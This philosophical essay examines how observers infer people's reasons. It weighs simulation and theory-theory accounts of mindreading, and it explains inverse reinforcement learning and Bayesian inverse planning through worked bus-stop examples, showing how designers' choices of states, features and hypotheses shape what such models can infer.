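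Seemann (2021), in *An Externalist Theory of Social Understanding*, develops a similar reply. Alice and a friend are about to leave for a gallery that closes in an hour. The friend says "let's go", and Alice nods but walks towards the fridge. She could be hungry, going to replace the bulb in the fridge, or practising a dance step. Seemann argues that the friend never has to search through all the possibilities, because what the friend knows and wants to find out limits the information available for an explanation. The friend wants to know why Alice is holding them up, knows that there is food in the fridge and remembers that Alice skipped lunch.

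Seemann explains well why the friend is not overwhelmed, but doesn't show that the friend's explanation would be correct. After another minute the friend may remember that Alice always checks the fridge door before going out, which suggests a different explanation. Seemann accepts that nothing in the friend's perspective settles which explanation is correct, and treats choosing between them as a separate question, but it is the main question for someone trying to infer Alice's reason. A limited perspective shortens the search but can exclude the true explanation, as it did in the model of bus passengers that included only crowding, waiting time and fares.

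### People who care about different things

Simulation becomes harder when the other person's priorities differ from the observer's. Gordon acknowledged this and wrote that the observer "tries to make adjustments for relevant differences". The observer therefore has to know which differences are relevant.

Sometimes this is easy. In a well-known experiment, a puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a box and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to a cupboard. Five-year-olds correctly say that Maxi will look in the box. They have to adjust for only one difference between themselves and Maxi, and the story has just drawn attention to it.

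At the bus stop, nobody points out to the observer what is relevant. Suppose the woman is boycotting the company that runs the red buses. An observer who has never thought about bus companies will imagine wanting to reach her destination, and so will wrongly expect her to board a red bus. To do better, the observer must adjust for her politics and can ignore her age, accent and taste in music, though on another day her age might be what matters.

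The philosopher Frank Jackson, along with Stich and Nichols, pointed out that a simulator also has to assume that the other person is similar. Davies and Tony Stone later formulated this assumption as the "Me-You Principle", which states that if my mental life would be a certain way in circumstances C, then, other things being equal, another person's will be the same in C. Robins reports in *Mindreading and Tacit Knowledge* that many simulation theorists accept this as harmless background theory. It is less harmless than it looks, because an observer has to know what to include in C and when other things are equal, which was also the difficulty in applying general laws about belief and desire.

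Simulation is still a good way to work out what follows from a known difference between two people, but it is much less help in discovering the difference. Once someone mentions the boycott, most observers can predict that the woman will let a red bus go and board a blue one, and that she might take a red one anyway if it started to snow.

### What it takes to know a theory tacitly

The reply that people hold a theory of relevance tacitly needs an account of tacit knowledge.

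Heal took the best available account to be one that Davies had developed from a suggestion by the philosopher Gareth Evans. A person tacitly knows a theory if two conditions hold:

- For each proposition of the theory, there is a separate state or element inside the person that helps to cause the step from premises to conclusions.
- The causal relations among these elements match the logical relations among the propositions.

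Davies illustrated this with reading aloud. Two people pronounce "dancer", "delusional" and "doctrinarian" correctly. One has memorised each word separately, while the other has a single inner state that produces the right sound for every word beginning with *d*. Only the second person tacitly knows the rule. They perform identically on these words, but changing that one state would affect all of the second person's *d*-words together. Robins adds that psychologists compare theories of reading by asking people to pronounce invented words, such as "gebful" and "gebic", which nobody can have memorised.

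This criterion caused trouble for simulation theory. In 1987 Dennett had argued that simulation depends on a theory. Simulating a suspension bridge in a high wind requires knowing a lot about suspension bridges, and he thought the same must be true of minds. Goldman replied that the cases differ because a person already has a mind and can run it on pretend inputs without knowing how it works.

Heal thought that this reply failed if tacit knowledge was what Evans and Davies took it to be. She imagined being able to unhook her own heart and feed it pretend inputs. If someone asked her what happens to a man's heart when he climbs three flights of stairs, she would consult her own and answer that it speeds up to 120 beats a minute. The size of her heart, its layout and the resilience of its muscle would each contribute to her answers. If an illness changed one of these features, a group of her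 predictions would change and the rest would stay the same. The criterion requires this pattern, so she would have a tacit theory of hearts just because she had a heart she could consult. By the same reasoning, someone who runs their own mind "off-line" to predict other people has a tacit theory of minds, and simulation becomes a form of theory-theory.

Davies had tried to keep simulation from collapsing into a theory of psychology. He proposed that a simulator imagines that it is raining, rather than imagining "I believe that it is raining." The intermediate steps are then about the weather, and a mechanism that handles thoughts about weather does not embody a theory of psychology. Heal objected that the simulator still starts with one thought about the other person's mind and ends with another.

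Robins thinks the collapse is real and has a further objection to Davies. In Robins's example, Vincent is trying to predict whether Yvonne, who wants to visit the zoo and plans to go if it is sunny, will go today. He has to keep track of whether she believes it is sunny or only wishes it were. Robins infers that Vincent's simulation must represent her mental states and not only the weather. The example shows that Vincent must keep beliefs and desires apart, but he could do so by having a pretend belief in one case and a pretend desire in the other. When he makes his own decisions, he doesn't confuse what he believes with what he wants, and he doesn't seem to need to represent his own mental states to avoid this.

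Stich and Nichols use "theory" so broadly that less depends on whether people use a theory or simulation. For them, any internally represented body of information about psychology counts. It may consist of laws, rules of thumb or typical cases, and the brain may store it as sentences or in a network of connections. They suggest that it may be more like knowledge of cooking or politeness than a physicist's knowledge. Most people probably have a theory of mind in this sense, but Heal directed her argument about relevance at a theory from which the effects of particular combinations of beliefs and desires would follow. A store of typical cases might contain no general principles about what matters in which circumstances.

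The argument from the unhooked heart also does not show that a theory of relevance exists. A physiologist can list the features of a heart that determine how fast it beats. Heal assumed for the sake of argument that people could know a comparable theory of thinking that gave specific predictions. She pointed out that the argument fails without such a theory. If there are no general principles of relevance, the causes inside a person's head have nothing to match.

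### What a trained network would have to contain

Neural networks are programs whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights adjusted by training. Nobody writes the rules that a network follows, so it can hardly have an explicit theory. In 1990 Davies denied that networks could have tacit knowledge either. Budding argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) that large language models, networks trained to predict the next word of a text, can meet Davies's criterion for tacit knowledge.

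Budding distinguishes tacit knowledge from mere conformity to a rule. A network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs conforms to a rule about the shape of their ears, and may conform equally well to one about the shape of their pupils. Its answers alone do not establish which rule, if either, describes what happens inside it. Changing the network provides better evidence. Meng and colleagues altered a language model's internal record of the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Berlin. The model's answers then also placed the Brandenburg Gate on the walk to the tower. This single internal change affected several answers that depend on the same fact, as the criterion for tacit knowledge requires.

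Extending the criterion from facts to relevance rests on analysis rather than experiment, but it is fairly clear what a researcher would have to find. Suppose a network reads descriptions of what people did and names their reasons accurately. If it has a tacit theory of relevance, some part of it must correspond to a general principle, such as that people avoid those they owe money to, and that same part must be at work in stories about buses, weddings and pubs. Disabling it should remove explanations based on debt from all these stories but leave explanations based on crowding or friendship unchanged. Another part must correspond to an exception, such as having the money in one's pocket, and must cancel the effect of the first part whenever the exception applies.

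Finding a part that represents debt would not be enough. A network can represent that a woman owes someone money without having any principle about when the debt matters to her. The principles would also have to be few and general, because a network with a separate part for every story would be like the reader who memorised each word.

If researchers looked for such a structure and found none, the network might still be good at judging relevance. Heal wondered whether the brain might turn out to be "a great connectionist tangle", and people judge relevance quite well. A reliable network with no such structure would be evidence that judging relevance does not require even a tacit theory. This would support Heal's doubts about theory-theory, although it would not show that the network simulates anyone.

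Such a result calls for caution because researchers may miss a structure they lack the concepts to describe, as Budding notes, and because the network may be less reliable than it seems. Budding cites a 2019 finding by Lapuschkin and colleagues that an image classifier was recognising horses by a watermark on all the horse pictures in its training set. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the classifier passed. Similarly, a network might give debt as the reason whenever "owes" appears in a story. Tests on similar stories would not reveal this, but a story in which the man on the bus owes money to the woman might.

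### Whether good enough is good enough

Rules of thumb offer a different way out of the problem, because they lower the standard an observer has to meet. Fodor had asked how people manage to take account of all the relevant evidence available to them, and Sperber and Wilson answer that people don't. For example, someone decides to cook osso bucco for Granny, remembering that she likes Italian food and praises a restaurant known for that dish. The cook also knows that Granny once said good veal was impossible to find any more, but doesn't think of it, even though it is relevant.

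In Sperber and Wilson's terms, a piece of information is more relevant the more it changes what a person believes and the less effort it takes to process. Suppose a lottery has prizes of $10, $500 and $1000. "You have won $500" is more relevant to a ticket holder than "You have won one of the three prizes", because more follows from it. It is also more relevant than a logical riddle with the same answer, because the riddle takes more work.

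Nobody can calculate these values for everything they might think about. Sperber and Wilson propose that the mind starts with whatever is easiest to notice or remember, puts more effort into a line of thought while it produces results, and drops it when it stops producing them. This method depends on relevant things tending to come to mind easily. Evolution and learning have made people notice sudden noises more than constant ones and faces more than feet, and the sight of a snake brings to mind what a person knows about snakes.

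They also have an answer to Fodor's fridgeons, his name for all particles while his fridge is on. Nothing interesting follows from being a fridgeon, whereas refrigerated food keeps longer and tastes different, and these facts have further consequences. People therefore have a use for the concept of refrigeration but not for the concept of a fridgeon.

Chow's objection that rules of thumb do not explain why people consider the right things applies here too. Considering only the top three items on one's grocery list would make any decision manageable, but the decision would usually be terrible. Saying that people stop searching when they find something good enough does not explain it either, unless one can say what makes it good enough. The best-studied rules of thumb apply mainly to choices between two unfamiliar options, which are a small share of the choices people make.

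Chow's own answer was that memory is well organised. Sperber and Wilson at least offer a reason to expect this, which is that evolution and learning favour it. But they admit they have no theory of memory of their own, so they do not explain how memory becomes well organised. They have a good reply to Fodor's demand that people consider everything, but their answer to how people find what they need is much less complete.

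Their account also fits some tasks better than others. It concerns what is worth thinking about for the thinker, whereas an observer needs to know what mattered to the person observed. At the bus stop, "the bus was full" comes to mind easily and satisfies most people's curiosity, so most passers-by would stop thinking about it. That is sensible for them, because a wrong answer would do them no harm, but someone deciding whether to lend the woman money should keep thinking.

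### An observer without human needs or upbringing

People who try to understand one another have usually grown up in similar ways. *What Is Mindshaping?* (Zawidzki, 2026) proposes "mindshaping" as an alternative to the view that humans cooperate so well because they are unusually good at reading minds. The term covers practices such as imitation, teaching and the enforcement of norms, which make the members of a group think and behave alike. According to *Mindshaping*, a review of Zawidzki's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he accepts that observers can rely on links between goals and ways of achieving them where evolution has shaped those links. He thinks that links between abstract beliefs and behaviour are dependable only where people have shaped one another. If so, an outsider should find it easier to recognise that someone is looking for food than that someone is boycotting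 a bus company.

The psychologist Ian Apperly draws on the same idea to explain why adults differ in their ability to read minds even though they all understand what beliefs and desires are. Apperly (2026) suggests in *Mindshaping* that using these concepts depends on expectations and norms that people get from their society. If so, a machine that had the concepts of belief and desire would still lack much of what it needed to read minds.

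*Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) examines mathematically whether shared culture makes the task manageable. It uses Bayesian inverse planning, a model that infers the goals most likely to have produced the observed actions. In general the model is intractable, meaning the time required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In the paper's illustration, a problem of size 20 takes about ten seconds and one of size 50 takes over 130,000 days.

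Zeppi and Blokpoel then used existing proofs about the model to check whether the ways a culture might simplify the problem would make it tractable. No known result shows that observing fewer actions does so. The problem does become tractable if people pursue few goals at a time and each goal has few possible values. Sharing the same goals is not enough, since the shared set could be enormous, and they know of no cultural mechanism that would keep the number of possible values small. Their analysis concerns the search among possible goals, after someone has decided which goals and actions the model can represent.

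A machine would have difficulty simulating people because it has no reason to mind waiting or to fear a creditor. If it used its own priorities, it would board the bus every time. It could still simulate people where it decides as they do, perhaps in finding a short route home. It could also learn to reproduce human decisions so closely that it had something like Heal's unhooked mind to use, but the similarity on which simulation depends would then come from training and extend only as far as the training had succeeded. Seemann suggests that an AI has no perspective from which to interpret people because it does not share their public world. This seems too strong for a robot with a camera and a job to do at a bus stop, though its designers would have given it the job and, with it, much of its sense of what to look for.

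A machine does not have to resemble people to have a tacit theory of them. For example, a machine that has never owed money could still learn that people avoid their creditors. A tacit theory could escape the problem of relevance if general principles of relevance exist and the machine's evidence is rich enough to learn them from.

Rules of thumb are easier to provide because they do not have to cover every case, and people who have shaped one another's habits are more predictable to outsiders as well as to each other. But evolution has not prepared a machine to notice faces before feet. If its designers decide what it notices, Chow's objection applies, because they have made the selection that needed explaining. If it learns what to notice from records of human behaviour, someone has to check that it has not learned to rely on an incidental feature, such as a watermark that happens to appear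 on pictures of horses.

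## How inverse reinforcement learning works and where relevance enters

The computer scientist Stuart Russell defined the task of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) uses his definition. In this task, a system infers an agent's reward function from measurements of the agent's behaviour in various circumstances and of its sensory inputs, together with a model of the environment.

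Knowing a person's reward function can be useful in itself. For example, a poker program could exploit an opponent's fondness for certain hands. It can also help a machine take over a task from a human expert. If a bridge closes on a driver's way to work, a record of the driver's usual turns is useless, but a program with a good estimate of what the driver wants from a route can plan a new one.

### The bus stop as a decision problem

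Before inferring anything, the designer has to describe the agent's situation formally. The usual description is a *Markov decision process*, which has these parts:

- A *state* describes how things stand at one moment, such as "bus at the stop, friend five minutes away".
- An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. The woman can board or wait.
- *Transitions* give the probability of each next state after each action. If she waits, her friend might be at the stop five minutes later with probability 0.9.
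- A *reward function* gives each state a number.

The next state depends only on the present state and the action, so anything from the past that still matters must be part of the state description. If the friend sent a text ten minutes ago, the present state has to include that she is on her way.

Giving every state its own reward soon becomes impractical, so many systems calculate rewards from *features*, properties of a situation that the model can treat as mattering to the agent. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features:

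> R(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + … + θₖfₖ(s)

Here each *f* is a feature of state *s*, and each θ is a weight that measures how much the agent cares about that feature. Suppose the first feature is 1 if the woman travels on the earliest bus and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if she travels with her friend and 0 otherwise. Her weights might be 1 and 0 if she cares only about speed, or 0 and 1 if she cares only about company.

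A planner then works out what an agent with those weights would do. It cannot simply compare immediate rewards, because waiting brings the woman nothing until her friend arrives. For each action, it adds the present reward to the rewards the agent can expect afterwards if it continues to act as well as possible. The total is the action's value, Q:

> Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

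The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps ahead adds 8.1 to the value of acting now.

### Which rewards would make this behaviour the best?

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, considered an agent that always chooses the best action. A reward function fits this agent if, in every state, the agent's action has a Q-value at least as high as that of any alternative. Ng and Russell characterised the full set of reward functions that meet this condition. The set is large and always includes the function that gives every state zero reward, which makes all actions equally good.

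They suggested choosing the candidate reward function that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin, which a computer can find efficiently. But the woman may have come close to boarding, in which case the margin between her options was not wide.

Ramachandran and Amir later proved that if the agent acts optimally and the observer knows what it would do in every state, Ng and Russell's method gives the same answer as assuming beforehand that most states have rewards close to zero and then picking the most probable reward function. The method therefore makes a general assumption about relevance, that few things matter to the agent. This is reasonable for many tasks, but it does not come from watching the agent.

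### Choices that are not always the best

People sometimes choose the worse option, and a single lapse would rule out every reward function under which it was a lapse. Later methods therefore assume that better actions are more probable but not certain. A common rule makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ(a)):

> P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) ÷ [the sum of exp(βQ) over all available actions]

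The number β measures how reliably the agent chooses the best action. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and if β is large, it picks the best action almost every time.

Suppose β is 2, and the woman wants only the quickest trip. Boarding has a value of 1 and waiting a value of 0. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, she boards with probability 7.39/8.39, or 0.88, and waits with probability 0.12. If she is meeting a friend, the values are reversed, and she waits with probability 0.88.

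Bayes' rule turns these figures into a conclusion about what she wants:

> P(reward | behaviour) is proportional to P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

The last term is the *prior*, the probability of a reward function before the observer has seen any behaviour. Suppose nine in ten people at this stop want the quickest trip and one in ten is meeting a friend. The woman lets the bus go. Multiplying each prior by the probability of waiting gives 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.108 for the quickest trip and 0.1 × 0.88 = 0.088 for the friend. Dividing the second figure by the sum of both gives the friend a probability of 0.45, up from 0.1. It is still slightly more likely that she wanted the quickest trip and acted against her own interest.

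The result depends heavily on β. If β is 5, missing a useful bus by mistake is very rare, and the same observation gives the friend hypothesis a probability of 0.94. Observers should therefore draw different conclusions from the same behaviour depending on whether they think the woman is absent-minded or careful.

### From two candidates to whole reward functions

Real applications have far more than two candidate reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir apply Bayes' rule to all the ways of assigning rewards to states. In a small example they give, at least three quite different kinds of reward function explain the same behaviour, so they keep a probability for each instead of selecting one. They cannot calculate infinitely many probabilities, so their program moves randomly through the space of reward functions, visiting the more probable ones more often, and averages the ones it visits.

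The prior can include what a designer knows about a task. In one of Ramachandran and Amir's examples, an agent explores a dungeon in an adventure game, seeking treasure and avoiding guards and traps. They note that whether a door is locked does not matter when the agent picks up the treasure chest, so they use a prior on which two states that differ in a single fact usually have similar rewards. This principle of relevance will often be right, but it can fail at the bus stop, where the presence of one particular passenger can make the woman want to avoid a bus she would otherwise welcome.

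*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) builds on a result of Abbeel and Ng. If an expert's reward is a weighted sum of features, a learner whose behaviour produces the same average feature totals will do as well as the expert, whatever the weights are. Many patterns of behaviour produce the same totals, so Ziebart and colleagues chose the one that adds no preferences beyond matching those totals. In their model, the probability of a whole route is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The program adjusts the weights until its predicted routes have the same average feature totals as the observed ones.

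They tested this method on 25 taxi drivers in and around Pittsburgh, using GPS data from over 100,000 miles of driving. The model had more than 300,000 states, one for each stretch of road. On trips not used in training, the model's most probable route shared an average of about 79% of its distance with the driver's route. A model that always predicted the fastest route averaged 72%.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a descendant of this method as the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning.

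### Adding what the agent believes

Psychologists use much the same mathematics as inverse reinforcement learning, under the name *inverse planning*, to model how people understand one another. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed people animated figures moving through simple mazes towards one of three marked places. In the model, each step carries a small penalty until the figure reaches its goal. If the figure walks all the way round a wall with a gap in it, the model gives a low probability to any goal that the figure could have reached sooner through the gap.

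These models assumed that the figure could see the whole maze, so its beliefs were always correct. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) presented a framework for inferring beliefs and desires together. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added what the agent perceives. A belief in such a model is a set of probabilities for the possible states of the world. The planner finds the best action for an agent with a given belief and desire, and the model then uses Bayes' rule to compare belief-desire pairs.

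The observer at the bus stop can now consider the possibility that the woman wants the quickest trip but thinks the bus is full. In that case, trying to board would waste her time, so waiting again has a probability of 0.88. Suppose the observer gives this explanation a prior of 0.1 and lowers the prior for simply wanting the quickest trip from 0.9 to 0.8.

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of waiting | Product | Result |
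|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the quickest trip | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.096 | 0.35 |
| She is meeting a friend | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.088 | 0.32 |
| She wants the quickest trip but thinks the bus is full | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.088 | 0.32 |

The probability that she is meeting a friend has fallen from 0.45 to 0.32, although her behaviour and the prior for the friend are the same. Before, the observer thought it only slightly more probable that she wanted a quick trip than that she wanted company. Now the observer thinks it about twice as probable, because a false belief can explain why someone who wanted a quick trip stayed at the stop.

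Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, encountered the same difficulty in methods for training simulated robots. Their system estimates both an expert's rewards and the expert's model of the world. They found that it could not distinguish a high reward from an expert's false optimism unless they added a prior about how accurate the expert's model was. The woman may wait because she values her friend's company highly, or because she wrongly believes that her friend is just round the corner. An observer who assumes that she is well informed will prefer the first explanation.

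The table already shows the effect of the list of explanations, though theorems set more general limits on what behaviour can reveal about rewards.

### Reasons that are not on the list

Suppose the woman is avoiding the man she owes money to. The table has no row for this explanation, so its prior is zero. Multiplying zero by any probability gives zero, so the explanation stays at zero however many buses she lets pass. A model can never infer an explanation outside its *hypothesis space*, the set of explanations it includes.

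More observation may even raise the probability that the model assigns to a false explanation. Suppose she is boycotting the company that runs the red buses, and three red buses go by. In the original model with two explanations, each bus she refuses multiplies the odds in favour of the friend explanation by 7.4. After three refusals, that explanation has a probability of 0.98.

A designer could reserve some probability for "some other reason". But Bayes' rule also requires the probability that the person would wait if she had that reason, and a planner cannot calculate this without knowing what the reason is. If the designer supplied a rough figure instead, the model might correctly indicate that its list was missing a reason, which would be useful, but it could not identify that reason.

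Baker and colleagues (2009) give an example of how the choice of hypothesis space affects an explanation. A woman walking down a street pauses, turns round and runs the other way. Their simplest model gives each agent one fixed goal, so it can explain her behaviour only as unusually erratic. A second model lets goals change, so it can explain that she changed her mind. A third includes subgoals, so it can represent an errand she has just completed, such as posting a letter. Behaviour that had a good reason can look like noise when the hypothesis space does not contain the true explanation.

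The list matters in larger systems too. In *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) inferred the rewards of two simulated agents working together on a search and rescue task. Each agent had to infer its partner's goals by choosing from a set of possible reward functions supplied by the researchers, who call the choice of these candidates "paramount". The method recovered rewards similar to the true ones when the set included functions close to the partner's real goals, but it did not settle on an answer when the set included functions with the opposite goals.

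### Where designers have already decided what matters

A designer judges relevance most visibly when listing the possible explanations, but several decisions come before that. One is the choice of *state description*. Baker and colleagues explain that the states of a Markov decision process contain "all relevant information" about the world and the agent. For a golfer, they list the hole, the score, the number of strokes and the position of the ball, which is fairly complete because golf has rules. For the head chef of a restaurant, they list the kitchen staff, ingredients, burners, ovens, implements and counter space. But a chef may also give a job to one cook because another has just had bad news from home, and no rule of cooking determines whether the description should include that news.

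The *features* further limit which reasons the model can infer. Ziebart and colleagues suppose that taxi drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel, maintenance and other factors, but their 22 features describe only road type, speed, number of lanes and type of turn. Safety and stress can affect the result only through these. If drivers avoid left turns, the model can learn to assign those turns a low reward, but not whether the drivers fear a collision or dislike waiting for a gap in the traffic.

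A weighted sum also gives each feature the same weight in every situation, which conflicts with the holism of relevance. A crowded bus may put the woman off at noon but not when it is the last bus of the night. The designer can add a feature for "crowded and not the last bus", but must first realise that the combination matters. Giving each combination of facts its own reward would avoid this problem, but 20 yes-or-no facts have over a million combinations, and the observer would see almost none of them. Systems that learn features from data can do some of this work for the designer. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) contrasts such learning with earlier work that relied on "hand selected features". The designer still decides which inputs the system receives.

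The list of *options* she is assumed to have affects the inference, even if anyone could see her doing each of them. Wilkerson's point that an action has many true descriptions applies here. Suppose the designer replaces "wait" with "wait on the bench" and "wait outside the café", and gives both the value that waiting had before. A woman who wants the quickest trip now waits with a total probability of 0.21 instead of 0.12, because the model contains two ways of waiting. The inferred probability that she is meeting her friend falls from 0.45 to 0.33.

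Ziebart and colleagues noticed a related effect in route choice. If two of three equally good routes begin with the same turn, a rule that assigns probabilities one turn at a time gives those two routes 25% each and the third 50%. Their own rule gives each route a probability of one third, but the result still depends on what counts as a separate route.

In other systems, a rule written in advance selects the relevant actions. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that infers which of four coloured gems a person and a robot are trying to fetch, based on their actions and any instruction the person gives the robot. To estimate what the person would say, the model removes ordinary movements from the plan, keeps actions such as handing over a key or unlocking a door, and passes them to a language model.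 The rule works because the researchers understood which actions matter in a game about keys and doors.

A designer must also decide which *beliefs* can differ from the facts. In the table above, the woman can be wrong about whether the bus is full, but not about the day of the week or the destination on the front of the bus. If she misreads a 16 as a 10, the model cannot represent her mistake.

Finally, the model must include an account of *how she plans*. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is trying to maximise total reward, is not experimenting, and follows a policy that does not change over time. A woman who skips her usual bus to try another route out of curiosity breaks the second assumption, and one who has recently grown tired of her usual bus breaks the third. A model is *misspecified* when its assumptions about how an agent chooses don't match how the agent really chooses.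 Researchers sometimes reduce misspecification by removing awkward behaviour from their data. Ziebart and colleagues discarded roughly 30% of the taxi trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. This is sensible when the aim is to recommend routes, but it could remove evidence about drivers' reasons, since a driver who circled the same block four times may have had an interesting reason for doing so.

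Inverse reinforcement learning can discover something about relevance, because it can learn which features on the designer's list matter to a particular person. After enough mornings at the stop, a model with 30 features might give crowding a weight near zero and company a large one, although the designer had no idea which would count. The hand-written programs that Dreyfus criticised could not do this. But the model still has not found any consideration that the designer left out. Nor has it found a situation in which a normally unimportant feature becomes decisive, unless the designer provided for that combination.

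### Jara-Ettinger's proposal

In *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* (2019), the Yale psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger proposes that people themselves do something like this. On his account, people have a mental model of how beliefs and desires lead to action, which works roughly like a reinforcement learning system. They predict someone's behaviour by running the model with the beliefs and desires they suppose that person has. To explain behaviour, they run it in reverse and compare how well different mental states account for what the person did.

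Unlike a general statement that people understand one another's reasons, the proposal explains how an observer can weigh several explanations at once and why the same action supports different conclusions in different surroundings. It also makes numerical predictions, which have been close to people's judgements in simple displays. It does not settle the dispute between theory-theory and simulation theory. Baker and colleagues point out that an observer might apply a theory of rational action or reverse their own planning, and that the same equations would describe both. To test which is right, they suggest measuring how observers themselves plan and checking whether this predicts how they interpret others.

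Jara-Ettinger's opening example shows what the proposal leaves unexplained. You are waiting in a coffee shop for a friend who has not turned up. You suspect she has lost track of time or got the date wrong. Then you remember that the shop has a second branch, next to her office, and realise she is probably there. Bayes' rule can explain why this hypothesis is better once you have thought of it, but not why the second branch came to mind when countless other facts about your friend and the city did not.

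Jara-Ettinger recognises a form of this problem in the way the models handle beliefs. Someone who sees Sally sip from a coffee cup and spit out old wine infers that she did not know about the wine. The observer does not consider whether Sally knows that she is standing on her feet or what the speed of sound is. But in the models Jara-Ettinger describes, a belief is a complete description of what the agent takes to be true, and the only way to find out whether some part of it matters is to test it, which was also the problem with Dennett's robot R2D1.

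Jara-Ettinger suggests that people avoid this by assuming that others share most of their beliefs and representing only the important differences. That would make the task much smaller. The proposal is very close to what Gordon said about simulation, and it leaves the observer with the same difficulty of knowing which differences are important.

Desires raise a similar issue. Someone buying coffee may want the drink, the company of friends or a short walk, and may be short of time or money. Jara-Ettinger accepts that we cannot tell from actions alone how many of these influenced the choice. He concludes that inverse reinforcement learning needs strong prior knowledge of the kinds of rewards people have, which kinds usually matter in each context, and which matter to particular people. Levin's approximate principles of salience would supply this knowledge. But Heal doubted that people have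 such principles in the form of a theory, and Jara-Ettinger does not explain where the knowledge comes from.

He also suggests using a neural network to quickly turn observed actions into candidate mental states, and a slower model with explicit beliefs and desires to evaluate them. This is the most promising version of the proposal because it treats thinking of explanations and comparing them as different tasks. It leaves the problem of relevance to the network. Whether a network could handle that problem depends on what it has learned, which the mathematics of inverse reinforcement learning does not determine.

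Jara-Ettinger also criticises the form of the models. A person may like coffee with sugar but neither alone, or want coffee only after eating, and a single number for each state does not show this structure. Another of his objections is that inverse reinforcement learning treats everyone as choosing in the same way. Two people with the same beliefs and desires may reasonably do different things, and people forget, grow impatient and miss solutions that seem obvious afterwards. An observer who knows that the woman panics easily knows something about her thinking that a list of her desires may not include.

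### Do a reward and a belief add up to a reason?

Suppose a model correctly infers that the woman wants a quick trip and believes the bus is full. It seems natural to say that the model has found her reason, since she would say "the bus is full" if someone asked her. A reward function alone would not have been enough, because it might record that she values standing at the stop, which is true only in the sense that standing there serves some purpose of hers.

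De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, develops this objection with the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. An inverse reinforcement learning system might infer that being vaccinated is rewarding for her. But Miriam values being vaccinated only because she wants to avoid the flu and believes the vaccine will help. De Font-Reaulx argues that a utility function, which only ranks outcomes by how much a person values them, cannot express that they value one outcome *because of* another.

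He proposes calculating an outcome's value to a person as its value in itself plus the difference the person believes it makes to other things they value. Suppose Miriam rates having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes the vaccine would reduce her risk from 10% to 4%. If being vaccinated has no value in itself, it is worth 6 to her. If she thought she was already immune, it would be worth nothing. A system with this information could also predict her attitude to a flu treatment, even if its data didn't include her choosing that treatment.

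This is a good objection to systems that attach rewards directly to people's observed choices. It is weaker against inverse planning, which already includes a planner and a model of the world. If the designer puts the reward on avoiding the flu and includes the vaccine's effect in Miriam's beliefs, the planner will choose vaccination for the right purpose. De Font-Reaulx himself notes that reinforcement learning has the tools for this, but the designer must still include the flu in the model.

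A model may have the correct reward and beliefs and still fail to identify a motivating reason. In the case where the woman has no ticket but stays only because of the man she owes money to, a model gives boarding 1 for the quick trip, subtracts 2 for the missing ticket and 2 for the man, and gives waiting 0. Boarding is worth −3, so she waits. The model may accurately describe everything she cares about and believes, but it counts the missing ticket, which isn't why she stays, as well as the man.

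Changing one fact at a time does not identify the decisive belief here. If she had a ticket, boarding would be worth −1, and she would still wait. The same would be true if the man were not there, so by this test neither belief made a difference. The model would need to represent which considerations occurred to her and which of them she acted on, and none of the models described here does so. A designer could add this, but the observer would then have to infer the course of her thinking as well as her beliefs and desires, usually from the same few seconds of behaviour.

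If she has fallen asleep on the bench, a model that assumes she is choosing to stay will attribute her staying to a desire, a belief or a lapse. Baker and colleagues told their participants that the moving figures were intelligent aliens with goals, and built the same assumption into their models. They describe further work on a two-level model, which first compares intentional and unintentional explanations of a movement and then infers a particular goal. A model of the bus stop could show that she was not acting for a reason, but only if its designer had included sleep as a possible explanation.

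## What theorems show behaviour can and cannot determine

Suppose an observer has watched the woman at the bus stop long enough to predict what she will do in any situation, so further watching would teach them nothing new about her behaviour. Several theorems concern what this observer could still get wrong about her, even with an accurate description of every situation she faces.

### One policy, many explanations

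In computer science, a *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action in each state. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person's policy as the result of a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and blind spots. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes a planner and infers only the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what happens if the observer has to infer both.

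"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. Perfect knowledge of what a person does therefore doesn't, by itself, rule out any reward function.

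Suppose she lets the bus go whenever her friend is on the way, and otherwise boards. All of these explanations fit:

- She values her friend's company and does what will secure it.
- She dislikes her friend's company and always does what is worst by her own standards.
- She wants nothing, and would behave like this whatever she wanted.
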